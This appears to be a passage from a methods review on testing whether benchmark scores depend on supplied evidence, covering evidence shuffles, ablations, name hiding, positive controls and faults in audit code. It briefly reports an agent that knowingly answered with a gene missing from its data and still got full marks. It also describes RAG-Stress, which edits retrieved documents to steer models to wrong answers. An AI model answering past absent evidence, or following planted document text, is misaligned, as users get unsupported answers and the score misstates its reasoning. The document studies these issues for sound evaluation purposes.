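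*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports even higher scores on questions about Mexican financial rules. On the 98 questions for which the retrieved text contained the full answer, ten models each got 95 to 98 right with the text and 16 to 36 right without it.

When every model scores near the maximum with the text, the gain from evidence (ΔEvi) mostly measures how little a model knew beforehand. In that test, gpt-oss-120b had the largest gain, 80.6 points, although it scored lowest both with and without the text. Kimi-K3 had the smallest gain, 63.3 points, because it knew the most beforehand. Ranking models by ΔEvi therefore would not show which one reads best.

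Models' knowledge also varies across tasks within a benchmark. In *TILES*, Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026) sorted 42 business-software tasks by where the answer could come from, and measured how much five models gained from a company's internal notes. The gain was 64.3 points when only the company's own systems held the answer, 18.1 when public documentation did, and 0.5, indistinguishable from zero, when the prompt already contained everything needed. An average over the whole benchmark would therefore depend on how many tasks of each type it included.

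In TILES, notes helped one model and hurt another on a group of six tasks about manufacturing data models. They raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 60.8% to 93.8% but lowered Claude Opus 4.8 from 98.8% to 90.8%. Sriram and colleagues suspect that the extra text distracted a model that could already answer correctly without it. Six tasks are very few, and the company that built the system under test also built the benchmark, but the two changes differ by 41 points, far more than the notes' average effect of 7.5 points on this group.

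A model may know the answer and still follow wrong evidence, so prior knowledge doesn't always bring ΔEvi close to zero. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows this with search agents, language models that look for answers with a search tool. From memory, six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of questions from the search benchmark BrowseComp, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. When they could search a document collection from which the researchers had removed all supporting evidence, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. As with the wrong images in EngIntervene, a shuffle could therefore give a large ΔEvi even on questions the model can answer from memory.

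The amount of text matters too. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compared the same questions with no evidence, with only the annotated evidence (the *oracle* condition), and with that evidence inside a long document. Xia then calculated how much of the possible gain survives in the long document:

Recovered share = (S_full − S_none) / (S_oracle − S_none)

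On artificial questions, Qwen2.5-14B had a recovered share of 0.999 with documents of 4,000 tokens (word pieces) and 0.163 with documents of 32,000. An audit using the longer documents could class the model as a weak reader, although it can use the same evidence almost perfectly in a shorter text.

The formula is meaningless if the oracle evidence doesn't help. Xia sorted 200 HotpotQA questions into 38 groups, and the evidence didn't help in nine or ten of them per model. All of these groups contained questions that compare two things. Without evidence, models already scored about 0.70 to 0.78 on them in F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Some of these results were probably due to chance, because the groups averaged only one or two questions each. With 500 questions, the number of such groups fell to between three and eight of 46. Even so, a positive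 average for the whole dataset can hide questions that the reader answers from memory or by guessing.

### What "stronger" should mean

Shao's four transformers are small models from 2018 to 2020. They learn a task from its training items, including any clues to the labels, and store few facts compared with current models. Most benchmarks now rank models that receive only a prompt and that may have been trained on much of Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's evidence. BERT's result on FEVER is a good reason to think that FEVER's evidence contains something a trained reader can use, but we can infer little from it about how much a current model's FEVER score depends on that evidence.

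If a benchmark ranks current models, the auditor should use some of those models as readers, with the same prompt and the same amount of text as in the ranking. The auditor can't assume that one model's results apply to the others, as the results for Opus and Haiku show. Ideally, the auditor would run the shuffle on every ranked model, but if that costs too much, they could choose a few that differ in size and developer.

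A high score doesn't reliably show which reader is stronger. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists of facts, Gemma 4 31B did worse than GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when answering from memory, but better than both when all three had the source page. *Decodable but Not Faithful* found a similar conflict between accuracy and sensitivity to evidence when comparing designs of a single FEVER model. Versions whose classifier received the claim reached about 84% accuracy. A version whose classifier received only the evidence was less accurate but more likely to change its answer when the evidence changed.

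The auditor can test a model's reading ability with facts that are missing from its training data. LiveBrowseComp contains 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before its construction, and every model scored below 2% on them from memory. If a reader does well on such questions when given the evidence, it is strong enough, and a ΔEvi near zero on other questions then points to prior knowledge or to clues in the query. The auditor needs to replace the test questions regularly, because later models' training data will cover the same events. The test passages should also be about as long and difficult as those in the benchmark, since the Qwen models' results varied so much with both.

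A small trained reader is still worth including because it takes little compute, its weights don't change, and it can learn clues that a prompted model misses, as the fine-tuned text-only models did on VSI-Bench. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of a family as a hypothesis about the form the information takes. In an audit, a trained reader tests whether the evidence adds something learnable from the dataset, and a prompted reader tests whether the models people care about use it.

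A clearly positive ΔEvi from one reader is enough to reject the claim that the evidence never matters, but near-zero results from ten readers don't prove that claim, because an eleventh might use the evidence. An auditor who wants to defend a benchmark therefore has a reason to keep trying readers until one gives a positive result. For this reason, the audit packet should list every reader tried and state which ones the auditor chose in advance.

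### Settings that change the result

"BERT" refers to a group of models of different sizes, so an audit packet should identify the exact checkpoint (the saved set of weights) or, for a commercial model, the dated version. Shao names only the model families and does not give the number of training items for SNLI or FEVER.

A capable model design can look weak because of how much data it was trained on or how long it was trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the effect of data by training BERT on increasing shares of SNLI. Their estimate of usable information stopped rising at about 80% of the training set, so more data of the same kind would probably not have changed it. An auditor can plot ΔEvi against training set size in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that after ten passes through the data, usable information had fallen to its lowest level for all four models they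 trained, while test accuracy had dropped only slightly. The models gave the correct labels lower probability but still mostly predicted them, which lowers a measure based on probabilities well before it lowers accuracy.

The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training items, matters more than Shao's ± figures suggest. SciBERT's two runs on FEVER differ by 0.024, at least six times the spread between shuffles in either run. SciBERT ranks ahead of DistilBERT and ELECTRA-small in the first run and behind both in the second. Two seeds are too few to measure this variation well, but they show that small differences between readers in the table mean little.

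For prompted models, the wording of the prompt takes the place of training. Hu and colleagues told models to answer every question when the evidence was provided, but let them decline when it wasn't. On 56 other questions without evidence, eight of ten models scored about the same under either instruction, while Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12.5 and 10.7 points higher when they had to answer. Such a difference can't explain gains of 63 to 81 points, but it could easily create or hide a small ΔEvi, so the instruction should be the same in every condition.

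Limits on reply length can have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5 returned ten empty replies when Hu and colleagues limited it to 768 tokens, so they reran it with a limit of 4,096. If empty replies count as wrong answers, as refusals often do, a limit that is too low makes the model appear to read poorly.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it always pick the most likely next word, didn't make its answers fully repeatable. Hu and colleagues ran two of their models three times each. The verdict changed on 3.1% of all questions for Qwen3.6-27B and on 8.3% for the weakest model in the test. Neither model's verdict changed on the 98 questions with complete evidence. Shuffled runs may therefore be noisier than the original run, so the auditor should repeat some of them with the same pairings to check.

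Finally, the packet needs to include the accuracy with unshuffled evidence, next to the score for always choosing the most common label. Shao does not report the unshuffled accuracies, so ELECTRA-small's ΔEvi of 0.256 on SNLI could be a fall from 0.90 to 0.64, by a good reader that also gets many labels right from the hypothesis, or from 0.60 to 0.34, by a mediocre reader that drops to chance. If a reader barely beats the most common label with unshuffled evidence, as on reconstructed HotpotQA, a ΔEvi near zero can't show whether the evidence matters.

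## Input ablations, placebos and positive controls

An evidence shuffle measures how much worse a reader does when it gets the wrong evidence, but not how well it could do with no evidence. An *input ablation* measures this by giving the reader only part of each item. A *query-only* ablation hides the evidence, and an *evidence-only* ablation hides the query.

In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao tested SciBERT on SNLI with only the hypothesis or only the premise. Accuracy was 0.5975 from the hypothesis and 0.3365 from the premise. Always choosing the most common label scores about 0.343, so the premise was useless by itself, while the hypothesis alone beat this baseline by about 25 points. Yet the same type of model lost 26 points when shuffling gave it the wrong premises. Performance on SNLI therefore depends on the premise, even though the hypothesis also leaks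 the labels.

The leak is probably larger than the score of 0.5975 indicates. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues scored 67.0% on SNLI with a simple bag-of-words classifier given only the hypotheses. Shao doesn't say whether SciBERT was trained on hypotheses alone, or trained on both sentences and then tested without the premise. The second procedure would normally give a lower score, because the model would have had no training on hypotheses alone.

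### Deleting, replacing, hiding and retraining

Reports often treat four operations as versions of the same test, although each changes something besides the content of the evidence.

| Operation | What it measures | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the evidence at test time | How this reader scores without it | Prompt length and format, and whether the reader declines or guesses |
| Replace it with another item's evidence | Whether it matters which evidence the reader gets | Adds text that can distract or mislead |
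| Hide the names | Whether the reader needs to know who or what the item is about | Removes useful background knowledge along with remembered answers |
| Retrain on partial input | How much a reader can learn from the remaining parts | The reader itself |

Deletion can raise a score by making the prompt shorter. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between a problem's description and its question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the inserted text was only blank space. This length effect matters little when the deleted text is a one-sentence SNLI premise, but could be large when it is a long document.

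How a model responds to missing evidence depends on how the auditor removes it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B still correctly answered 64.3% of the questions it had got right with the X-ray, while Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When the X-ray was replaced with a photograph of a cat, both models answered "no" to all the questions of this kind that they didn't decline. Each therefore kept only the correct answers that had been "no", which were at most 41.3% of those it had originally got right.

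Lan, Walter and colleagues found a similar difference in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) when they added "unknown" as an answer option. Gemma-12B never chose it when the image was missing, but chose it for 78% of questions when the image was three-quarters random noise. An auditor who replaced images with noise would therefore see many more "unknown" answers than one who deleted them.

Replacement keeps the prompt's format, but the new text isn't neutral. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, while "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, probably because it served as an example of the task. So evidence from another item can hurt or help a reader even if it contains nothing about the query.

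Deletion and replacement can even give opposite directions for the same change. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (Wang, 2026) tested a small vision-language model on 2,000 medical questions before and after fine-tuning. The scores below are percentages.

| Model | Right image | No image | Another image | Loss from deletion | Loss from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.70 | 36.45 | 31.25 | 15.25 | 20.45 |
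| After fine-tuning | 52.80 | 36.20 | 34.55 | 16.60 | 18.25 |

After fine-tuning, the model seems to depend slightly more on its images if measured by deleting them, and slightly less if measured by replacing them. The decrease is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −4.50 to +0.10 points. Still, if the team reports only that it "removed" the images, readers can't tell which result to expect.

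Hiding names is supposed to stop a model from remembering the answer, but it also removes information that the model could legitimately use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had a language model predict credit-rating downgrades from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. The original transcripts gave better predictions than the anonymised ones, even though the calls and downgrades came after the model's training data ended and it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. For example, a plan to lay off 10,000 people may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, and the model can't tell which case it is reading about when the name and number are hidden.

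The effect of hiding names also varies between benchmarks. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that hiding names sharply lowered scores on RGB, a benchmark in which models answer from retrieved documents, but raised them on TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that the names in TruthfulQA's questions prompt models to repeat popular but false claims.

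Hiding names may also fail to prevent recall. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) checked its method on data the models had clearly memorised. Hiding the name of the chemical property made no difference to recall, which fell to chance only when the prompts also disguised the molecules' structures and the values to predict. Without such a check, a small drop in performance after hiding names could mean that the model doesn't need the names or that it worked them out.

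Retraining on partial input tests what a new model can learn from that input, not how the original model uses complete input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this retraining to teaching a person from examples with the context removed. The person has to learn the clues that remain, but might have learned the task properly from complete examples.

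They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 0.70, and another on complete items, which scored 0.91. They then took 300 items that simple models could solve by exploiting such clues, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. In one, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which changed the label for "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from contradiction to entailment. The complete-input model gave the new label for about 73% of the edited items, so it was using the premise. Its accuracy was only 42% on items that changed from neutral to entailment, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%.

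A high query-only score is therefore a warning that a reader *could* ignore the evidence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up with more tasks and datasets, found that some models trained on complete items do rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

### The warning from reconstructed HotpotQA

On reconstructed HotpotQA, shuffling the evidence had almost no effect on BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA-small, with ΔEvi at most 0.002, or about one item in 600. A model that saw only the question scored 0.975. These two results seem to suggest that the benchmark doesn't need its evidence.

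With 578 FULL labels and 22 CONFLICT labels, a reader that always answers FULL scores 0.963, and its ΔEvi is zero whatever the evidence contains. The three transformers may have always answered FULL. Shao lists "reader collapse" among the explanations, along with the skewed labels and the clues in the questions.

Few random donors have a different label from the item, so even a perfect reader that takes every label from the evidence alone would have a ΔEvi no larger than their share:

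2 × 578 × 22 / (600 × 599) = 0.071

If the reader instead answered FULL whenever the question and evidence didn't match, it would lose only the 22 CONFLICT items, giving a ΔEvi of 0.037. The observed 0.002 is lower than either value, so the three transformers probably made little use of the evidence. But on this benchmark, even a reader that depends completely on the evidence would look almost independent of it by FEVER's standards.

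The question-only score is hard to interpret too. At 0.975, the model got 585 items right, seven more than the majority baseline. There are many ways to reach that total, and the two most extreme are very different:

| Possible result | FULL right (of 578) | CONFLICT right (of 22) | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always answers FULL | 578 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Finds every CONFLICT item | 563 | 22 | 0.99 |

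In the first case, the model beats the baseline on seven items and loses on none. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two models got right, gives a p-value of 0.016. In the second case, the model beats the baseline on 22 items and loses on 15, and the p-value is about 0.32. Overall accuracy doesn't show which case occurred, so an audit packet should give the accuracy for each label.

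Skewed labels caused the same problem in the X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. In one group of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so always answering "yes" would score 100%. A text-only language model scored 91.8% on this group, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, which received the images. On questions that needed the image, Gemma was 10.4 points ahead of the text-only model in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items.

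The shuffle results are a warning about the benchmark, labels and readers together, but they don't establish that the evidence is irrelevant. The labels in reconstructed HotpotQA may not need the evidence, since the rule that assigns them doesn't require a reader to judge what the paragraphs say. But the readers may also have missed much of the text. The evidence consists of all the paragraphs retrieved for a question, BERT can read only 512 tokens at once, and Shao doesn't describe how the audit handled long inputs.

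### An audit of life-science benchmarks

In October 2026, Brilli and Georgila varied names and evidence separately to find out which a model's answers depended on. Their main test has 286 items, each pairing a gene with a disease. Claude Opus 5 predicted whether a drug programme aimed at that gene would advance beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. Each prompt included a dossier of genetic data, such as the strength of the link between the gene and the disease.

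| Condition | Change to the prompt | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| As written | None | The ordinary score |
| Blind | Opaque codes replace the names | Whether the score survives without names |
| Delete | A note that there is no evidence replaces the dossier | Whether the dossier affects the score |
| Placebo | Another item's dossier replaces the original | Whether deletion matters because of content |
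| Recall | Asks for the recorded outcome, with no dossier | Whether the model already knows the answer |
| Positive control | Adds a line that is right 95% of the time | Whether the audit can detect use of evidence |

Accuracy was 0.783 with the prompts as written and 0.531 with the names hidden, close to the 0.521 from always giving the same answer. The blinded prompts still contained all the numbers in the dossier, so the numbers weren't enough to recover the original score. When the team kept the names and deleted the dossier, accuracy rose to 0.836. A rerun of 150 items with complete logs, which showed no searches or browsing, gave similar results: 0.760 as written, 0.560 with the names hidden and 0.807 without the dossier.

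The deletion test alone can't show whether the model ignored the dossier, was confused by it, or used it on some items. Accuracy rose by about five points, or 15 more correct answers, when the dossier was deleted. The dossier may have spoiled 15 answers and improved none, or it may have spoiled 35 and improved 20, in which case the model did use its content on some items. The shorter prompt or its different format could also explain the change. A fall in accuracy would be just as ambiguous, because deletion can make a model decline to answer or guess.

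The placebo was meant to test whether the model used the information in the dossiers, but the dossiers contained too little of it. On the same 286 items, a simple classifier trained on 17 genetic features scored 0.495, no better than guessing. The model was less accurate with the item's own dossier, another item's dossier or a dossier with scrambled numbers than with no dossier. Swapping one uninformative dossier for another can't show whether a model would use an informative one. Brilli and Georgila therefore recommend that auditors first confirm that the original evidence predicts the answer.

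#### What the model remembered

The recall probe tested whether the model could state what was on record for each pair, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. The model gave a definite answer for 238 pairs, and 83.6% of those answers were correct. Its predictions without the dossier were correct for 84.9% of the same pairs and matched its recall answers for 93.7% of them.

Someone with a good knowledge of biology might guess many outcomes without having seen the record. So the probe also included a question about how many drug programmes the source database listed for each pair, which biology alone doesn't determine. For the 218 pairs with a numerical answer, the model's counts had a rank correlation of 0.654 with the true counts. The model also labelled 73.4% of the benchmark's pairs as recognised, compared with 6.3% of pairs absent from the data.

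The model evidently had some access to the recorded information, but this doesn't prove that it used the information to make its predictions. A test planned in advance found no association between recognising a pair and predicting its outcome correctly (p = 0.37).

The team also tried replacing each gene's name with a description of its function instead of a code. The model identified the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions, but from only 2 of 72 prompts with codes. Codes hide the gene better, but they also prevent the model from using what it knows about the gene's biology. The 25-point drop therefore reflects the loss of both remembered outcomes and useful knowledge.

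#### When names stop mattering

Brilli and Georgila also hid the names in four sets of published tasks, where the prompts supplied different amounts of information.

| Task | Items | Information in the prompt | With names | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about biological sequences | 21 | The sequences | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| Database questions | 35 | A key to look up | 0.629 | 0.171 |
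| Choosing genes for an experiment | 50 | A description of the research | 0.660 | 0.120 |
| Finding the gene behind a trait | 147 | A name and a list of candidates | 0.742 | 0.082 |

On the last task, guessing would score 0.093, so hiding the names removed the model's entire advantage. A question that supplies only a trait and a list of genes tests knowledge, and nobody could answer it without knowing the trait, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the task is flawed. The problem is when people use the score as evidence that a model can analyse data.

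These tasks differ in many ways besides the amount of evidence, so a better comparison comes from 96 questions in LitQA2, a benchmark about research papers, whose prompts included the passage with the answer. The team blacked out an increasing share of the words in each passage, but never the names. They then ran every version both with the names shown and with the names hidden.

| Words removed | With names | Names hidden | Cost of hiding names |
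|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| 33% | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.010 |
| 66% | 0.865 | 0.771 | 0.094 |
| 100% | 0.531 | 0.396 | 0.135 |

Names made no difference with the full passage, but they mattered more as the passage disappeared, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The passage itself also had a clear effect, since accuracy in the column with names fell by 46 points when all the other words were gone. Removing evidence in steps is more informative than deleting it all at once because the auditor can see whether the score falls along with the content. This result comes from one model and one way of removing words, and may not hold for others.

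### What a null result needs

If removing or changing the evidence has no measurable effect, the auditor should show that the test could have detected one. A positive control does this by using a case where the evidence is known to matter. In the clinical test, adding a line that agreed with the correct answer 95% of the time raised accuracy to 0.962, while accuracy was 0.479 when the line had no relation to the answer. The model followed the line in at least 99% of cases in both conditions.

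This shows that the prompts, the model and the scoring can together detect a decisive piece of evidence. But following a single line is much easier than combining a dozen genetic measurements, so this result doesn't show that the model could have used an informative dossier. A good positive control should resemble the real evidence in length and difficulty.

FEVER, the positive control for Shao's audit, has a similar limitation, because its evidence is much shorter than the retrieved paragraphs in reconstructed HotpotQA and its labels are far less skewed. A closer control would keep the HotpotQA questions and paragraphs but assign new, balanced labels that depend on a fact in the text. If ΔEvi stayed near zero on those labels too, the readers would be the cause.

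The auditor also needs to report the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the test would probably find. For a paired comparison with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, it is approximately:

Minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × standard error

The comparison with and without the clinical dossier had a standard error of 0.0165, so it could reliably detect differences of about 4.6 points or more, and would usually have missed a true effect of two points. In reconstructed HotpotQA, an auditor could balance the labels by keeping all 22 CONFLICT items and 22 of the FULL ones. If a shuffle changed whether the reader was right on 30% of these 44 items, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.80 × √(0.30 / 44) = 0.23, or 23 points. Balancing would fix the skew, but the test could still miss a 20-point effect, so the auditor would have to build more CONFLICT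 items.

The formula doesn't work when no item changes, as with the complete LitQA2 passages, because the estimated standard error is then zero. If hiding the names changed the result for 3.1% of such questions, a sample of 96 would contain at least one change about 95% of the time. This gives a limit of about three points on how far hiding names lowers the score. The sequence task has only 21 questions, so the same reasoning would give a limit of about 14 points even if no result changed.

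### Editing the evidence instead of removing it

Many of these difficulties disappear if the auditor changes the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* for 18 questions about single-cell data. For each question, they prepared one version of the data with harmless changes, one without the relevant evidence, and one in which the evidence supported a different answer. They checked every version with a statistic chosen in advance, such as which cell type had the highest average activity of a gene. The check also showed that the original data didn't support the official answer to four other questions, which they left out.

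AI agents based on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any. Only 41% of their runs passed a stricter test, which required the agent to answer correctly at first, react when the evidence disappeared, and follow the evidence when it changed. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks from the benchmark.

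On ten questions about genes, hiding the names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. In the clinical test, hiding names had reduced the model to guessing. The results probably differ because the gene data determine the answer, so an agent that can't rely on memory can use the data instead.

The result of such a test also depends on what the auditor tells the model about its sources. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents found by a search. They changed one statement in a document so that it supported a particular wrong answer, and tested the systems under two instructions. The strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one let the model rely on its own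 knowledge when it conflicted with the documents. On one question, a model kept the correct answer, *Tomb Raider*, under the soft instruction but switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

The team counted how often a model adopted the wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without documents. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 did so about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. Averaged over all systems, the gap between the two instructions was 10.9 to 13.5 points on the three question-answering datasets. Human reviewers approved 88.1% of a sample of 1,000 edits, and excluding the rest hardly changed the gap.

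The direction of this effect is expected, since the strict instruction asks for this behaviour. On TriviaQA, the choice of instruction changed average accuracy with unedited documents by at most about half a point in each group of models. Two auditors could therefore report the same ordinary accuracy for a model and disagree by more than ten points about how closely it follows its evidence. When Zhou and colleagues reworded both instructions without changing their meaning, the gap stayed between 7.8 and 11.6 points for the two models they tested. Whether the instruction lets the model overrule the documents seems to matter more than its exact wording, so an audit packet should include the full instruction.

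## Faults in the audit's own code

A bug in an audit's program can produce a precise result that has nothing to do with the benchmark. For example, a program might shuffle the evidence correctly and save it in a new field, but build the reader's prompts from the old one. The prompts then never change, so a reader with repeatable answers has the same accuracy in every shuffle, and ΔEvi is exactly zero with no spread between shuffles.

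It is easy to write shuffling code that doesn't shuffle anything. In *shuffle one column in pandas dataframe*, a forum discussion from January 2019, a programmer tried a suggested command for shuffling a column of names. It ran without an error but left the order unchanged. Pandas, a Python library for working with tables, probably undid the shuffle by matching each value to its original row when it wrote the column back.

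ΔEvi is also zero if the program drops the evidence from both runs, and the accuracy may still look normal. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on image benchmarks, and in every case the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. A program that dropped all the images would therefore still report more than half of the usual accuracy.

### Five kinds of fault in one audit

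In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe the faults they found in their own audit of five safety benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ (social bias in question answering), ToxiGen (recognising toxic statements), CrowS-Pairs (preference for stereotypes) and XSTest (needless refusal of safe requests). They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each benchmark.

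The audit edited each item in three ways. Format edits changed details such as capital letters, semantic edits reworded the text, and attribute edits changed the thing the benchmark is about, for example by making a toxic statement harmless. The team then compared the average sizes of the resulting score changes:

CSR = Δattr / max(Δfmt, Δsem, 0.01)

A ratio above 1 means that attribute edits changed the scores more than superficial edits did. The 0.01 keeps the ratio finite when superficial edits change almost nothing.

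One format edit changed the labels of the answer options, but the program that built the prompts ignored the field containing the new labels. The team fixed this program without noticing that a newer scoring program had its own copy of the same code. When they checked the edits against the old program's prompts, only 0.2% of the edits to TruthfulQA and 1.8% of those to BBQ had no effect. In the prompts used to score the model, none of the edits to either benchmark had any effect. Li and colleagues call an edit that leaves the scored prompt unchanged a *silent no-op*.

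Another fault was in how the code read answers. It searched Qwen's replies to TruthfulQA for fixed text patterns, found an answer in only 44% of them, and counted the other 56% as wrong. The share of replies that a program can read is called *parseability*. A format edit that changes how a model phrases its replies can change parseability, and therefore the score, even when the model's answers stay the same.

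Three faults affected the scoring itself:

- **CrowS-Pairs:** The program treated the more stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct answer. Mistral's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but it meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype.
- **TruthfulQA:** The dataset listed the correct options first, so a model that favoured early options scored too well. Qwen got a perfect 1.000. It scored 0.485 after the team shuffled the options and switched to a version with one correct answer per question.
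- **ToxiGen:** The scorer looked for two target words among the 50 most likely next tokens. On most items neither word was there, so both got a log-probability of minus infinity and the scorer chose the most common label. Format and semantic edits then changed nothing, while attribute edits changed the score by 0.2 because they changed the answer key. By the formula, that gives a ratio of 20.

The fourth class of fault was a bootstrap that resampled original and edited items separately, when the comparison needed each original to stay paired with its edited version. For a Llama model that the team later dropped, the interval was 26.4 wide around a ratio of 9.5. The team did not rerun the same data with a paired bootstrap, so the size of the error is unknown.

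The last fault was in the interpretation of the ratio. BBQ's attribute edits change the demographic group in a question, and a fair model should give the same answer. Qwen's answers didn't change at all, so its ratio was zero, which would normally suggest a broken benchmark. But Qwen scored only 0.34 on questions with three options, which is close to chance, so it may have been guessing.

After the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The team had introduced the ToxiGen fault while repairing the silent no-ops, and noticed it only when they looked at the log-probabilities.

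### Six checks and no confirmed results

Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result must pass before it counts as confirmatory.

| Check | Condition | Status in their audit |
|---|---|---|
| G1: edits and answers get through | Under 20% silent no-ops in the scored prompts; parseability of at least 0.95 for pattern-based scorers | Partly implemented |
| G2: the model can do the task | Unedited score at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline | Implemented |
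| G3: the ratio has a usable denominator | Format or semantic edits change the score by at least 0.02 | Implemented |
| G4: paired uncertainty | Bootstrap keeps each item's results together | Implemented |
| G5: expected behaviour | Each benchmark labelled by whether attribute edits should change the answer | Proposed |
| G6: repairs tested | Every scoring fix comes with an inspection of the scorer's output and a test that fails on the old code | Proposed |

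None of the ten results could be confirmatory, because two of the checks had only been proposed. Even a faultless audit of perfect benchmarks would have produced no confirmatory results, so their absence is not evidence against these benchmarks.

Three other results were ineligible because the edits didn't reach the scored text or the ratio didn't suit the benchmark. Three relied on scorers that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. One of those two, Mistral on XSTest, had the highest ratio of all, 84.86. Superficial edits had changed Mistral's score by only 0.012, and its unedited score of 0.565 was too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

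The remaining two results, both on TruthfulQA, passed every implemented check and counted as exploratory. Their ratios were 13.04 for Qwen and 8.33 for Mistral. But both have a Δattr of exactly 1.000, so every attribute edit changed the score on all 200 items. For Qwen, each of the three edits would have had to make all 97 correct answers wrong and all 103 wrong answers right.

That happens automatically if an edit reverses the answer key and the model's answers stay the same, either because the model ignored the new wording or because it never received it. The high ratios would then come from models that didn't respond to the edits. An earlier version of the program reversed the labels, and Li and colleagues list that fault as repaired, but they don't comment on the 1.000. Their no-op rates for each benchmark cover only format edits, so they can't show whether this explains the high ratios.

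Li and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are a matter of judgement. They chose the 20% limit after seeing no-op rates between 0 and 83%. With 200 items, two standard errors can be as large as 0.07, far above the 0.02 threshold in G3. Moderate changes to the thresholds left the ten classifications the same, but raising the G3 threshold to 0.10 would have failed Qwen on TruthfulQA.

Allowing 20% of prompts to stay unchanged is too lenient for an evidence shuffle. Once the auditor has excluded donors with identical evidence, any unchanged prompt indicates a bug.

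This is one case study with two models, one prompt template and faults that the team happened to find. It shows that such faults occur in practice, but not how often. Li and colleagues also name five other kinds of fault that they didn't encounter, including results matched to the wrong items.

### The same faults in an evidence shuffle

Most of these faults could also occur in an audit that reports ΔEvi.

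| Fault | Effect on ΔEvi | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| The reader gets the original evidence in the shuffled run | Falsely zero | Share of prompts unchanged by the shuffle, measured on the text the reader received |
| The program can't read most replies in either run | Falsely close to zero | Parseability in each run |
| The program reads fewer replies in the shuffled run | Falsely large | Parseability in each run |
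| The scorer always returns the same label | Falsely zero | Number of predictions for each label; share of items without a usable score |
| The answer key is reversed | Wrong sign, with two labels | Accuracy for each label, and some items checked by hand |
| Shuffled results are matched to the wrong items | Falsely large | Item numbers next to predictions and labels |
| The bootstrap breaks the pairing | ΔEvi correct, interval wrong | Both results for every item |
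| Correct answers shouldn't depend on the evidence | Zero is correct but looks like a defect | The result expected before the test |

With two labels, reversing the answer key turns an accuracy of *a* into 1 − *a*. If the true accuracies are 0.90 with the original evidence and 0.60 after shuffling, the program reports 0.10 and 0.40, and ΔEvi changes from 0.30 to −0.30. A strongly negative ΔEvi is therefore a reason to check the key.

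A reader that gives almost the same answer every time is harder to interpret. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, the FEVER reader abstained on nearly every shuffled item. That reader was probably a classifier choosing from a fixed list of labels, so unreadable replies are unlikely to explain the abstentions. But if an auditor used a chatbot and the program recorded unreadable replies as "not enough information", the results could look the same, and the auditor could tell the difference only by checking the raw replies.

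The clear effect on FEVER doesn't prove that the shuffle worked on reconstructed HotpotQA, where ΔEvi was near zero. In Li and colleagues' audit, every format edit reached the scored prompts for ToxiGen and XSTest, while none did for TruthfulQA and BBQ. There is no sign of such a bug in Shao's audit, but the paper doesn't report the share of inputs the shuffle changed, a figure that would rule it out.

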